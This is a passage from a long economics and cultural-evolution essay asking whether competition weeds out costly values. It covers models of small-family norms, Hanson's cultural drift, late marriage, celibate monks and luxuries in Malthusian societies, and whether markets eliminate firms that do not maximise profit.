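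Their model compares descendants with imitators and leaves out wealth, which the dream-time argument also depends on. The number of imitators is a third measure of a value's success, alongside reproductive and resource fitness. For example, a celibate preacher who lives on alms may leave ten thousand disciples but no children or money.

Small-family norms are the standard example of maladaptive culture because they lower reproductive fitness. But in Richerson and Boyd's account, they spread by helping people get good jobs, so they may raise resource fitness.

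### How a norm can spread by winning converts

A simple model in the style of Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who pioneered the mathematics of cultural transmission, shows how many converts a small-family norm needs. Suppose couples who hold the norm have two children and all other couples have three. Children start with their parents' norm. Each child from a large family then takes a random adult as a role model, and if that adult holds the small-family norm, the child adopts it with probability *b*. Nobody converts the other way. While the norm is rare, its share of the population changes each generation by a factor of about

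2/3 + *b*

The first term accounts for holders having two-thirds as many children as other people, and the second counts converts. The norm spreads if *b* is more than one-third. For instance, if 10 adults in 1,000 hold it and form five couples, they have 10 children, while the other 495 couples have 1,485. About 15 of the other couples' children have a small-family role model. If half of those 15 convert, the next generation has about 17 holders among 1,495 people, so their share rises from 1 per cent to nearly 1.2 per cent.

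Prestige makes it much easier for the norm to spread. If small-family adults are twice as likely to be chosen as role models, perhaps because more of them are teachers, the second term doubles and the norm spreads whenever *b* is more than one-sixth. If half of the children with such role models convert, the norm's share grows from 1 per cent to 11 per cent in five generations and 55 per cent in ten, even though its holders always have fewer children than their neighbours.

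The small-family norm may still not spread to everyone. Once nearly everybody else holds it, the remaining large families grow as a share of the population if more than two-thirds of their children keep their parents' norm, as Amish children do.

Published models add reasons why conversion might become more common as societies develop. *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size* (Ihara and Feldman, 2004) models two traits. Parents pass on the first, such as a liking for education. The more common it is, the more people learn the second trait, family size, from teachers and other non-parents. People with fewer children are also more likely to reach influential positions. Colleran reports that if parents are even slightly biased towards passing on a taste for education, small-family norms spread faster than they could from parent to child alone. A later model by Elhanan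 Borenstein and colleagues connected several populations and found that small-family norms can spread from educated groups to less educated neighbours. That may partly explain why Thailand and Colombia have lower fertility than the much richer United States.

Falling death rates could have a similar effect. In *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues modelled fast and slow reproducers in a population with limited room. Suppose that with plenty of room, births would add 6 per cent a year to the fast reproducers' numbers and 4 per cent to the slow reproducers', and that the net rate at which people convert to slow reproduction is 0.02. In the model, fast reproducers then take over if more than 3 per cent of people die each year, slow reproducers take over if fewer than 2 per cent do, and both persist in between. When few people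 die, few places open up for the fast reproducers' extra children, while people keep converting to slow reproduction. This result depends on limited room in the simplest version of the model, but Wodarz and colleagues found the same pattern when the room kept expanding.

All of these models help explain how small families spread, but not how they began. Colleran notes that most of them assume that high-status people have fewer children. It is also unclear whether low fertility would last. In a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues, large-family preferences eventually take over if children reliably inherit their parents' preferences. Small families persist only if new ways of life keep appearing and drawing people away from what their parents wanted.

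### The loss of contact with relatives

Relatives have a genetic interest in each other's children that friends and colleagues lack. Newson, Postmes and colleagues therefore suggested in *Influences on communication about reproduction* that relatives encourage each other to have children slightly more than non-relatives do. In a village where most conversations are between relatives, this bias would keep large-family norms in place. The norms would weaken as people move away for work and talk mostly to non-relatives.

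In a test of this idea, 379 women read a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman whether she should have a baby. The older woman was Nicola's mother in some versions and a friend in others. Each participant wrote the older woman's reply and then gave her own opinion. When Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, the odds of favouring pregnancy were about a quarter as high among participants who wrote as the mother as among those who wrote as the friend. When Nicola was comfortably off and had a supportive husband, the odds were about twice as high among those who wrote as the mother.

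The second result matters more for fertility in rich countries, but it is weaker, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The replies participants wrote on the older woman's behalf also did not differ reliably between mothers and friends. Only the private opinions differed reliably, and opinions do not spread norms unless people express them.

Newson and colleagues then built a model to find out what such a bias would do over many generations. Let *p* be the share of people with a large-family norm and *A* the weight of relatives, as opposed to non-relatives, in what young people learn. Relatives promote the large-family norm with bias *B*ₖ, even if they don't hold it themselves, and non-relatives promote the small-family norm with bias *B*ₙ. After one round of learning, the share is

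*p*′ = *p* + *A* *B*ₖ (1 − *p*) − (1 − *A*) *B*ₙ *p*

If the two biases are equal and family size has no further effect, the share of people who hold the large-family norm, *p*, settles at relatives' weight, *A*. If that weight fell from 90 to 20 per cent, the share holding the norm would eventually fall from 90 to 20 per cent too, however small the biases were.

Newson and colleagues also include large families' advantage in numbers, and conclude that even a small bias can have a large effect. This holds only if the advantage is also small. If large families have three children and small families two, and both biases are 10 per cent, the large-family norm settles at about 84 per cent even when relatives' weight is only 20 per cent. The biases would have to be about 50 per cent to bring it down to 38 per cent. The loss of contact with relatives probably contributed to the fall in fertility,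 but a slight difference in encouragement seems too weak to have caused most of it, unless people with small families are also much more likely to become role models.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson now thinks low fertility is one symptom of a wider problem, which he calls cultural drift. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he distinguishes three reasons why a culture might change. People may be responding to conditions, perhaps including wealth, in ways that evolved long ago. Cultures that work badly may lose out to others. Any other change is drift, and Hanson sees no reason to expect it to help a culture survive. Unlike drift in biology, which is random, Hanson's kind can have a steady direction.

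He argues that four things have made drift more dangerous:

- Less variety: a few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which nations and then a shared world elite have largely absorbed.
- Weaker selection: peasant communities that made many mistakes could succumb to famine, disease or invasion, but rich and peaceful cultures rarely die.
- Faster change in the environment: an economy that doubles in less than twenty years soon makes old norms out of date.
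- Faster change within cultures: people now admire activists who overturn norms, and most of those changes have little to do with what helps a culture survive.

Cultural variety matters because nobody can test a shared norm alone. A couple can try a new recipe, but they can't find out what would happen if everyone married at 35. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk Robin Hanson gave in 2024, Hanson thinks selection between species matters more than selection within them, and he compares a world with one culture to a genus with one species.

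Hanson also draws a comparison with firms. Managers can dismiss almost anyone and stand to gain much from a healthy company culture, yet company cultures tend to decay, and most attempts to rescue them fail. Hanson says industry improves mainly because better firms replace worse ones. His interviewer, Jim Rutt, had turned two companies around, but at one he did so by replacing 100 of its 110 staff. If managers with that much power struggle to fix a company's culture, nobody is likely to steer the values of a civilisation, where leaders have much less power and weaker incentives.

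In 2024, Hanson wrote that he had come close to this theory in his 2009 dream-time essay but missed it. He had noticed that variety and selection had declined, but not that cultures were changing faster from within. Because he was comparing our era with the distant past and future, he had not asked how the effects would build up during the dream time, or how painful it might be to bring selection back. The theory of drift makes the present look less stable than the 2009 essay did, because the mistakes that wealth lets people survive also accumulate.

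Hanson's recent posts are mostly about remedies. In "Directed Culture Trials", from October 2026, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. His 2009 essay had instead predicted a lasting return to well-adapted habits. Repeated collapses would also interrupt the slow rise of the owners whose fortunes grow fastest, if those fortunes fell along with everything else.

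### Can cultures correct themselves?

A culture that is doing badly can copy a successful one much faster than the successful one can replace it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example from New Guinea, which appears in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019). Groups that raise more pigs can make more alliances and feed more people, so they tend to expand, but their prestige also leads neighbours to adopt their customs. In 1971 the leaders of the village of Irakia were worried about their poor pig herds. After a series of meetings, they decided to adopt the customs of the Fore, a larger group known for its pigs.

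This is a good reply to the claim that cultures can be corrected only by dying out. But the Irakians had a neighbour to copy, and they could see its success by counting its pigs. If elites everywhere share the same norms, there are fewer neighbours with different norms to learn from. The groups with the most children today also have little prestige among people who might copy them; few families in Seoul, for example, want to live like the Amish.

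Cultures can also correct themselves by reasoning. Hanson (2024) doubts that they do so enough, and writes in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". That may be so, but people could still use reason to notice and correct the worst changes. For example, governments have noticed low birth rates and are spending money to raise them, though so far with modest results. Reasoning may also do little to change the minds of couples who understand the consequences of small families and still prefer them.

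A further objection is that Hanson's category of drift is too broad. A norm that spreads because it suits ambitious people, or because teachers promote it, is selected for how well it attracts imitators. Hanson would call the result drift because nothing makes it good for the culture. But random change and change driven by this kind of selection need different remedies, and the second is easier to predict. It can also happen without a decline in cultural variety, since celibate priesthoods flourished in a world full of peasant cultures.

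It is also uncertain how much culture contributes to low fertility. Irons (2009), in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, agrees that low fertility is maladaptive, but thinks evolved drives may be producing it because the environment is new, as they would with C. G. Darwin's pill. He complains that researchers have done little to test Richerson and Boyd's theory directly. The Amish example does not settle the question, because the Amish differ from their neighbours in more than whom they copy. Their children leave school early and start work, which makes a large family cheaper.

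Genetic evolution might eventually limit how far culture can reduce reproductive fitness. In Boyd and Richerson's early model, particular customs can lower the number of descendants, but only if the capacity for culture increases fitness overall. People who were less easily persuaded to have small families would leave more descendants, so resistance to persuasion could spread. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, points out that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's models are of little use for studying such limits, because genes and culture do not evolve together in them. Resistance that spreads through upbringing, as among the Amish, could have the same effect much sooner, because genes change slowly.

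### When copying slows selection and when it speeds it up

Learning from non-parents can hold back selection on reproductive fitness for as long as small-family norms keep winning enough converts. The effect on resource fitness depends on which way people convert, and the dream-time argument becomes stronger if they join the group whose wealth grows faster. Suppose the two owners are now two large groups of owners, each with half of all wealth. The reinvestors' wealth again grows at 5 per cent a year and the spenders' at 4 per cent, so the spenders' share falls to 12 per cent after 200 years. If the owners of 1 per cent of the spenders' wealth also become reinvestors each year, because they admire the larger fortunes, the spenders' share falls to 12 per cent in about 83 years.

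Now suppose instead that people switch only from reinvesting to spending. If 0.5 per cent of the reinvestors' wealth passes to spenders each year, the spenders' share stays at half indefinitely. That is about a seventh of the reinvestors' wealth per generation, which seems plausible, since heirs also learn values from friends and teachers. If the rate were 1 per cent a year, the spenders would end up with nearly all the wealth.

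People who copy the rich might copy their spending or their saving. They can see a billionaire's houses and art collection more easily than the returns the billionaire reinvested. In New Guinea, groups with many pigs gained prestige partly by giving pigs away. If admirers copy the generosity or the art collecting, the success of reinvestors will lead to more spenders. It will lead to more reinvestors if admirers read business biographies and copy the saving. Richerson and Boyd's example of professionals suggests that people do copy habits that bring income, at least when the habits are part of a visible career.

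The passing of wealth from reinvestors to spenders protects non-adaptive values only if it affects all reinvestors about equally. If some families tie up their money so that no heir can redirect it, those fortunes will grow at the full 5 per cent and outgrow the rest. A trust deed, or an AI's standing instructions, could keep a fortune reinvested, much as plain dress and early school-leaving help keep the Amish in their community.

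## Costly values in pre-industrial societies near subsistence

Until about 1800, most people lived far closer to subsistence than either of the two owners. If scarcity removes values that reduce their holders' wealth or number of descendants, it had thousands of years to do so. Yet poor societies supported monks who had no children, had women who married many years later than they could have, and built royal tombs from millions of tonnes of stone. Either these practices reduced wealth or descendants less than they seem to have, or Malthusian conditions remove such values less reliably than the dream-time argument requires.

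### The Malthusian equilibrium

In the standard model of Malthus's argument, death rates fall as income rises, while birth rates may rise or stay level. Because land is fixed, income per person falls as population grows, so the population settles where birth and death rates are equal.

Births and deaths can balance at an income well above what people need to survive. Suppose yearly deaths per 1,000 people equal 60 minus a fifth of an income index, and income per person doubles whenever the population falls to a quarter of its size. The table compares a society where women marry young with one where late marriage prevents a quarter of the births.

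| | Early marriage | Late marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths per 1,000 people a year | 40 | 30 |
| Income per person | 100 | 150 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 years | 33 years |
| Population | 100 | 44 |

The late-marrying society is 50% richer and can stay that way indefinitely, but it has fewer than half as many people. Plagues and wars also raise survivors' incomes if they keep death rates high.

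Selection begins when both customs exist in the same economy. Early and late marriers then face the same wages and death rates, so the number of early marriers grows one percentage point a year faster. If children follow their parents' custom, late marriers lose share as fast as the spender did in the two-owner case, and income falls back towards 100. A custom of late marriage should therefore be fragile, even though it makes everyone better off.

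### Late marriage in north-western Europe

In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal observed that west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, women had typically married in their mid-twenties and many had never married. In *How the West "Invented" Fertility Restriction*, Voigtländer and Voth (2013) estimate that this pattern prevented 25 to 40 per cent of possible births. In seventeenth-century England, women first married at 25 on average, and 17.5 per cent never married. Married couples had children about as fast as the Hutterites, who reject birth control, so the whole reduction came from marrying late or not marrying.

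Voigtländer and Voth trace the custom of late marriage to the Black Death, which killed between a third and half of Europeans from 1348. Survivors had more land each, so landlords turned from grain to sheep and cattle, which need more land and fewer workers. Ploughing takes strength, but women could tend animals as well as men could, so their wages rose. Landlords hired them by the year as live-in servants and dismissed those who married, so many young women put off starting a family to keep earning. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that without livestock farming, English women would have married more than four years earlier.

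On this account, late marriage lasted because it raised the incomes of the women who practised it, though not their number of descendants, and it ended when women's opportunities to earn changed. During the eighteenth century, grain became more profitable relative to meat and milk, and cottage industry let women earn money while raising children. The average age at which English women married fell from 26 in 1700 to 23 by the 1830s, and population growth rose from zero to 1.75 per cent a year.

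Marriage ages rose after 1600, as land became scarcer and times harder, and fell only when women had new ways to earn. If a preference for early marriage had passed strongly from parents to children, selection should have gradually lowered marriage ages from the start. People were mostly responding to conditions, and selection has little effect on a custom that depends on wages.

### Did the values of the rich spread?

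Late marriage was also more common among the poor, so richer couples had more children. *Survival of the Richest* (Clark and Hamilton, 2006) used English records from 1585 to 1638 and found that, among men who left wills, the richest had about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Because the population grew slowly, many children of the rich had to take humbler occupations than their parents. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Gregory Clark argued that they brought thrift, patience and hard work with them, and that these habits eventually spread through English society. If he was right, Malthusian conditions did select on values, and they favored people more like the reinvestor than the spender.

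De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, counted people who never married or had no children as well as parents, and found that the middle class had the reproductive advantage.

A larger problem for Clark is whether children resembled their parents closely enough. Ohler (2026) tests this in a London School of Economics working paper, *Selection and Evolutionary Growth in pre-Industrial Germany*, using church records of about 150,000 people from Wittgenstein, a poor, hilly part of western Germany. Couples of high occupational status had one to two more surviving children than couples of low status, mainly because the wives had married younger. Child mortality hardly differed between the two groups.

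If children had always inherited their parents' status, this kind of advantage would have transformed the population. Ohler imagines two groups of equal size, one in which couples raise 3.7 children and one in which they raise 3. After ten generations, the first group makes up 89 per cent of the total.

Ohler estimated how much status children inherited by comparing sons with their fathers and grandfathers. Occupation is only a rough guide to a family's standing, so comparing only fathers and sons makes inheritance look weaker than it was. The father-son link was 0.304 and the grandfather-grandson link was 0.192. Measurement error weakens both links by the same factor, so dividing the second by the first cancels it and gives about 0.63. On average, a child therefore inherited about 63 per cent of a parent's underlying advantage, and about a tenth of the advantage was left after five generations.

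Ohler then simulated 20 generations, or about 500 years. The average level of whatever inherited qualities bring high status rose by only 5 or 6 per cent with the German figures. It rose by around 20 per cent with figures from England, where other researchers have estimated an inheritance rate of about 0.8. A rise of 50 per cent required an average inheritance rate of about 0.87, at which half of an advantage remains after five generations.

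The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav have a narrower theory that does better. They propose that some parents preferred to spend more on training each child, even if they could then afford fewer children. The trained children earned more, so they could eventually support larger families. In Ohler's simulations, this preference can spread even in Germany. But that result assumes that training raised incomes by more than it reduced births, and that children always inherited the preference. Ohler measured neither, and the preference stops spreading if it is only weakly inherited.

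These results count against the dream-time argument's assumption that heirs keep their predecessors' values. If thrift could not spread far because thrifty people's grandchildren often lacked it, selection could not easily have removed a taste for idleness or art either. However, Ohler measured social status, and a particular value might pass from parent to child more faithfully than status does.

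### Monks and their brothers

Like the Shakers, monasteries have to recruit other people's children. In Tibet before the 1950s, monks probably made up 10 to 25 per cent of the male population. Parents often chose this life for a child too young to decide, so selection would act mainly on the parents' willingness to give up a son.

Sending a son to a monastery could even give parents more grandchildren, if it saved the family from dividing a small farm. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues tested this in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022), using a 2017 survey of 530 households of Tibetan farmers and herders in western China. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and their wives had started having children earlier. Fathers of monks had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers. In the accompanying model,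 selection can favour celibacy when parents decide, but not when the boys decide and their celibacy helps their brothers only by reducing competition.

Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, reply that the gain to brothers is too small. Suppose an ordinary son has one unit of children. If one of two sons becomes a monk, the other has 1.75 units, less than the 2 they would have had between them, so the parents lose. If one of three sons becomes a monk, the other two have 3.5 units in total, more than the original 3, so the parents gain. But Chinese policy limited these families to three children, so few had three sons.

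They also object that the comparison of grandfathers included men with only one son, who would rarely send him to a monastery. The original team responded in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* by repeating the analysis for the 236 men with at least two sons. Fathers of monks still had about 14 per cent more grandchildren, but the uncertainty ranged from 14 per cent fewer to 51 per cent more. It is therefore unclear from the survey whether having a celibate son leaves parents with fewer descendants.

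The objection about family size also applies to the past. In a Malthusian equilibrium, the average couple raises only two surviving children, or one son. If family sizes vary randomly around that average, only about 10 per cent of boys have two or more surviving older brothers. If Tibetan monks made up much more than a tenth of men, many must have come from families with just two sons, where the survey's figures imply a loss of grandchildren. Perhaps dividing land did more harm then than it does now. Otherwise, religious teaching must have persuaded parents to accept fewer grandchildren.

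Evidence from other societies suggests that inheritance matters. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, compared 352 societies and found lifelong religious celibacy mainly in monogamous ones where families pass on wealth, especially land. In medieval and early modern Europe, for instance, limits on who could inherit pushed younger sons into the clergy or the army. The link with monogamy is strong, but the link with inherited land is less certain, and the study did not directly measure competition between siblings. Buddhism and Christianity also account for much of the pattern, so their teachings may be part of the explanation.

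### Monuments and other people's surplus

Monuments differ from celibacy because the people who want them can make others supply the labour and food. The pharaoh Khufu's pyramid contains some 2.3 million blocks of stone. Archaeologists commonly estimate that 20,000 to 30,000 people worked on it at a time, for about two decades. Egypt then had perhaps one to two million inhabitants, so the builders made up between 1 and 3 per cent of the population. The king could feed them with grain collected from farmers, whether or not those farmers cared about the pyramid.

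The Malthusian model shows how a ruler can keep this up for centuries. Suppose a king takes a fifth of all income in the early-marriage society from the table. At first the peasants have only 80 units each, and more of them die. The population shrinks until income per person before tax reaches 125, which leaves 100 after tax, as before. The main lasting effect of the tax is that there are 36 per cent fewer peasants, each no poorer than their ancestors were.

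A smaller population could still leave a society open to conquest by a neighbour with more soldiers. A rival king who collected the same tax and spent it on an army would have an even greater advantage. Egypt had deserts on both sides, which made invasion difficult, and its rulers kept building tombs and temples for more than two thousand years after Khufu, though they never again built a pyramid as large as his. Monuments may also have made up for some of the resources they used by impressing subjects and rivals, but a king who had little to fear could build them even if they didn't.

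### Luxuries and selection between societies

Ordinary people in a Malthusian society can have luxuries too. Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, divides goods into "bread", which increases population, and "flowers", which people enjoy but which do little to keep them or their children alive. In equilibrium each person has just enough bread to keep the population level. Living standards, *U*, then depend on how good the society is at producing flowers compared with bread:

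*U* = *c* × (*B* / *A*)^β

*A* and *B* are the productivity of bread and flowers respectively, β measures how much people care about flowers, and *c* is constant as long as tastes and the bread requirement stay the same. If β is one-half and growers learn to produce twice as many flowers, living standards rise permanently by 41 per cent. If farmers instead learn to produce twice as much bread, the population quadruples, under the same assumption about land as in the marriage example. Living standards then fall by 29 per cent because more people share the flowers.

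English history gives this some support. Wu finds that in the three centuries before 1800, the price of barley and oats, the staples of the poor, strongly affected population growth, even though these grains made up only about a tenth of the economy. The price of wheat, beef, cotton or candles hardly mattered. Other researchers cited by Wu estimate that tea, coffee and sugar had added the equivalent of at least 16 per cent to English incomes by the end of the eighteenth century. Potatoes, by contrast, account for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900.

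So scarcity of food does not by itself remove luxuries. But Wu then has to explain why living standards did not rise for thousands of years, since craftsmen should have improved their techniques at least as fast as farmers did. Wu's answer is selection between societies. Places rich in flowers attract migrants and invaders from places rich in bread, who bring their own skills and tastes. Bread-growing therefore spreads more easily than flower-growing, and the newcomers dilute the local taste for luxury.

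Wu simulated a hundred neighbouring regions where luxury techniques improved twice as fast as subsistence techniques. Without migration, living standards rose about tenfold in 10,000 years. They did not rise at all with migration, even when only one person in a thousand would move each year to a neighbouring region twice as rich. When people copied only techniques better than their own, living standards rose for a long time before levelling off.

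Wu cites the cities of northern Europe as evidence of such migration. Between 1600 and 1650, deaths there exceeded births by 0.33 per cent a year, yet the cities grew by 0.32 per cent a year because country people kept moving in. But crowded cities would have spread disease with or without luxuries. Newcomers may also have picked up city tastes faster than they diluted them.

Wu's examples of conquest are also mixed. Song China had an income per head of about $1,500 in the eleventh century, in 1990 dollars, compared with around $450 in most ancient societies. It first paid tribute to the Khitans, former nomads who had seized part of northern China. The Khitans developed manufacturing and fell to the Jurchens. The Jurchens then conquered half of Song China, grew comfortable and fell to the Mongols. Each of these peoples may have lost its independence because of luxury. But the conquerors kept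 acquiring the tastes of the conquered, so the victories of austere peoples did not remove the desire for luxury.

Deliberate austerity had a similar fate. The kingdom of Qin punished commerce, restricted entertainment and rewarded farming. It conquered six rival kingdoms, uniting China in 221 BC, but its dynasty collapsed within fifteen years. Wu argues that Qin's distrust of commerce still influenced later Chinese governments.

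### How farming displaced foraging

Farming is the clearest case in which competition removed a way of life that people had reason to prefer. Early farmers generally worked longer than foragers, ate a poorer diet and suffered more famines. In Wu's terms, farming was a bread technology, so it increased the population and made each person's life worse. A single family might still gain by planting crops, since most of the harm came later, through crowding. A band that foresaw the harm and refused to farm would have faced hungrier, more numerous neighbours looking for land.

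Farming took thousands of years to spread from the Middle East to northern Europe, and the genes of the first farmers spread along much the same route at much the same time. If foragers had just copied their neighbours, they would have kept their land and the genes would not have travelled so far. So in much of Europe farmers replaced or absorbed foragers, which is selection in the strict sense. The farming population did not have to grow fast, because a population that grows by 0.1 percentage points a year more than its neighbours becomes 20 times larger relative to them in 3,000 years.

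Whether the slower-growing group disappears depends on how much land it can hold. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu 2022) models two groups of hunter-gatherers competing for territory. If a group with ten times as many people always gets ten times as much land, both groups have the same amount per person, and the group more inclined to have children can drive the other to extinction. If the larger group gets only about six times as much, each member of the smaller group has over 50 per cent more land than each member of the larger one. The smaller group's advantage grows as it shrinks, until its numbers stabilise. Foragers survived in deserts and the Arctic, where farmers could not use the land.

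The same condition helps explain why late marriage and monasteries lasted while foraging mostly did not. A farming people could take a forager's hunting ground, but an English couple with eight children could not take the farm of a neighbour who had married late, because courts protected the neighbour's title. History therefore gives good evidence of selection between societies near subsistence when the more numerous one can seize land, but much weaker evidence of selection between families who live under the same law.

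## Whether markets eliminate firms that do not maximise profit

Firms, like families under the same law, cannot seize each other's property, but they can take each other's customers, and a firm that loses too many closes. Many economists have therefore expected competition to remove firms whose owners care about anything besides profit. If they are right, markets already remove such firms in the way the dream-time argument expects competition to remove owners whose values do not help them compete.

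### Profit without the motive

In the classic statement of this idea, markets can select for profitable firms even if those firms do not seek profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict this without knowing the travellers' reasons. If the petrol moved to another road, the travellers stranded there would start moving again, although nobody had changed course.

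For Alchian, a firm survives if it makes some profit. This requires doing better than its actual rivals, but not coming close to the maximum possible profit. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he writes. A long life doesn't prove that a firm is well run either, because some firms could last that long by chance. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

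Milton Friedman (1953) went further, arguing that businesses prosper and expand if their behaviour happens to maximise returns, and otherwise shrink unless outsiders keep adding money. Economists could therefore treat the survivors as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers believed they were doing. To critics who had objected that managers describe their decisions quite differently, Friedman replied that asking managers was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

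The two versions have different implications for values that reduce profit. If all the bakers in a town close for August because they love the seaside, they can all survive under Alchian's test. Friedman's conclusion holds only if someone eventually opens a bakery that stays open all summer and takes enough trade from the others to ruin them. Alchian's paper can support either emphasis, and *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim it.

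### Routines and steady conditions

The economist Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that high profits this year lead to selection only if the firm behaves the same way next year. This is Lewontin's condition of transmission. A shop that hits on the best price by luck and then guesses again will have more money, but the good price will not spread. Winter thought that routines play the role of genes in firms. In a 1982 book with Richard Nelson, he modelled firms that start with fixed decision rules and grow by reinvesting the profits from using them.

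Selection also needs fairly steady conditions, because the rule that is most profitable under some conditions may not be the most profitable under others. A shop with a full warehouse does well in a shortage, but the rest of the time a shop that keeps little stock does better. If shortages happen every few years, neither kind of shop may get far enough ahead to drive the other out of business.

### How maximising payouts can ruin a firm

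Even in steady conditions, maximising profit may not be the best way to survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm with a cash reserve. Its earnings vary randomly around a positive average, its owner decides how much to pay out, and it fails if the reserve runs out. They define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the interest rate.

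An owner who maximises profit in this sense sets a ceiling on the reserve. Below the ceiling, a dollar is worth more kept in the firm, where it helps prevent failure, than paid to investors. Above it, the extra safety is worth less than the dollar, so the owner pays out the whole surplus. Because the reserve never rises above the ceiling, a run of losses eventually uses it up. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm is certain to fail and that its expected lifetime is finite.

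A more cautious owner could pay out a fixed sum each year that is less than average earnings, and let the reserve grow without limit. If average yearly earnings are *m*, yearly payouts *w*, the variance of yearly earnings *s* and the starting reserve *y*, the probability that the firm never fails is

1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y* / *s*]

For example, suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The reserve ceiling that maximises payouts is about $84 million, and a firm that follows this policy and starts with a full reserve lasts about 120 years on average. If it instead starts with the same reserve but pays out only $5 million a year, it has an 88 per cent chance of lasting forever.

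The cautious firm is the worse investment, because its expected payouts are worth about $94 million today, compared with $200 million for the other firm. But $94 million is more than the $84 million investors put in, so they will fund the cautious firm if they have nowhere better to put their money. Dutta and Radner argue that this is the normal situation. The most productive firms can use only so much capital, so the going rate of return settles below what they could pay. Their owners can therefore make less than the maximum profit and still raise money. New profit-maximisers keep entering the market, but they keep failing, while the number of permanent survivors grows. Eventually almost none of the surviving firms are profit-maximisers.

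The speed of this process depends heavily on impatience. If the interest rate in the example is 10 per cent, the ceiling falls to $57 million and the average lifetime to 28 years. The model leaves out takeovers, and a firm that keeps accumulating cash is an obvious target. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover might limit hoarding.

These results refute Friedman's conclusion, but they do less to show that the spender in the two-owner case would survive. Spending on paintings drains a reserve just as dividends do, and the firms that outlast the profit-maximisers do so by keeping more of their earnings, as the reinvestor does.

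Dutta and Radner also identify a case in which Friedman would be right. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and as often as they liked, no investor would accept less than the maximum return. Real firms are hard to copy, partly because good managers are scarce. If owners could copy AI managers at little cost, markets would come closer to this case.

### When inefficient firms win

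Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, give Friedman more support, but only under strict conditions. Their first model has no uncertainty and no outside finance, so a firm grows only from revenue that its owner does not spend. If two owners are equally patient, and one maximises profit while the other consistently earns a lower return, the profit maximiser drives out the other.

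This result can reverse when owners differ in patience. If an efficient firm turns $100 of inputs into $110 of sales and its owner reinvests 92 per cent of that, it has about $101 to spend on inputs the next year. A less efficient firm that turns $100 of inputs into only $106 of sales, but whose owner reinvests 97 per cent, has about $103. An owner can therefore make up for running a less efficient firm by consuming less of what it earns.

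Changes in prices can also protect inefficient firms. If a firm is the only maker of something people need, competition cannot eliminate it, because the price would rise until making the product was profitable. In one of Blume and Easley's simulations, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. Two efficient firms each specialise in a different good, and people want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions. After a profitable year, a specialist expands, produces too much and makes a large loss. Two less efficient firms are less exposed to these swings because they make both goods, and they end up with all the capital. If the specialists merged, they would drive out the less efficient firms instead. But an inventor who joins the market with one of the efficient techniques and a third of all the capital can lose everything.

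Outside investors could prevent this by funding only the most profitable firms, but only if they forecast returns correctly. Blume and Easley show that investors who misjudge a firm can keep it open by repeatedly putting in more money. Investors who judge the firm correctly but like what it does could also keep it open this way.

### The gap between good and bad plants

Efficiency varies widely among firms in the same industry, which it would not if competition left only the best. Syverson (2010) reviews the evidence in *What Determines Productivity?* Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is over five to one.

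Less productive plants are more likely to close in nearly every country and period that researchers have studied, so some selection takes place. But the best plants cannot take over a whole market if their costs rise as they expand, or if some customers prefer a rival's product. Any plant above some minimum level of productivity can then stay in business. Collard-Wexler (2007), in *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry*, finds that a concrete plant at the 75th percentile produces 25 per cent more than one at the 25th, and that the less productive plant's profits are $300,000 lower. Wet concrete soon hardens, so a plant faces little competition from a more productive one a hundred miles away.

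Productivity also seems too unstable a trait for selection to work quickly. Syverson puts the statistical link between a plant's productivity in one year and the next at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean that the plant kept its whole advantage. If advantages faded at that rate every year, between 8 and 33 per cent would remain after five years. The true figure is probably higher, because measurement errors make the link look weaker than it is, as they did in Ohler's comparison of fathers and sons.

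Productivity is only part of what keeps a plant open. Most studies measure output by sales revenue, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, study industries where they can observe prices and quantities separately. Plants that make more from the same inputs tend to charge less, so earlier studies had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival. A bakery with slow ovens and devoted customers may outlast a faster one. If the customers are devoted because they admire how the owner treats the staff, the sales they bring cover at least some of the cost of the owner's kindness, as with the costly signals discussed earlier.

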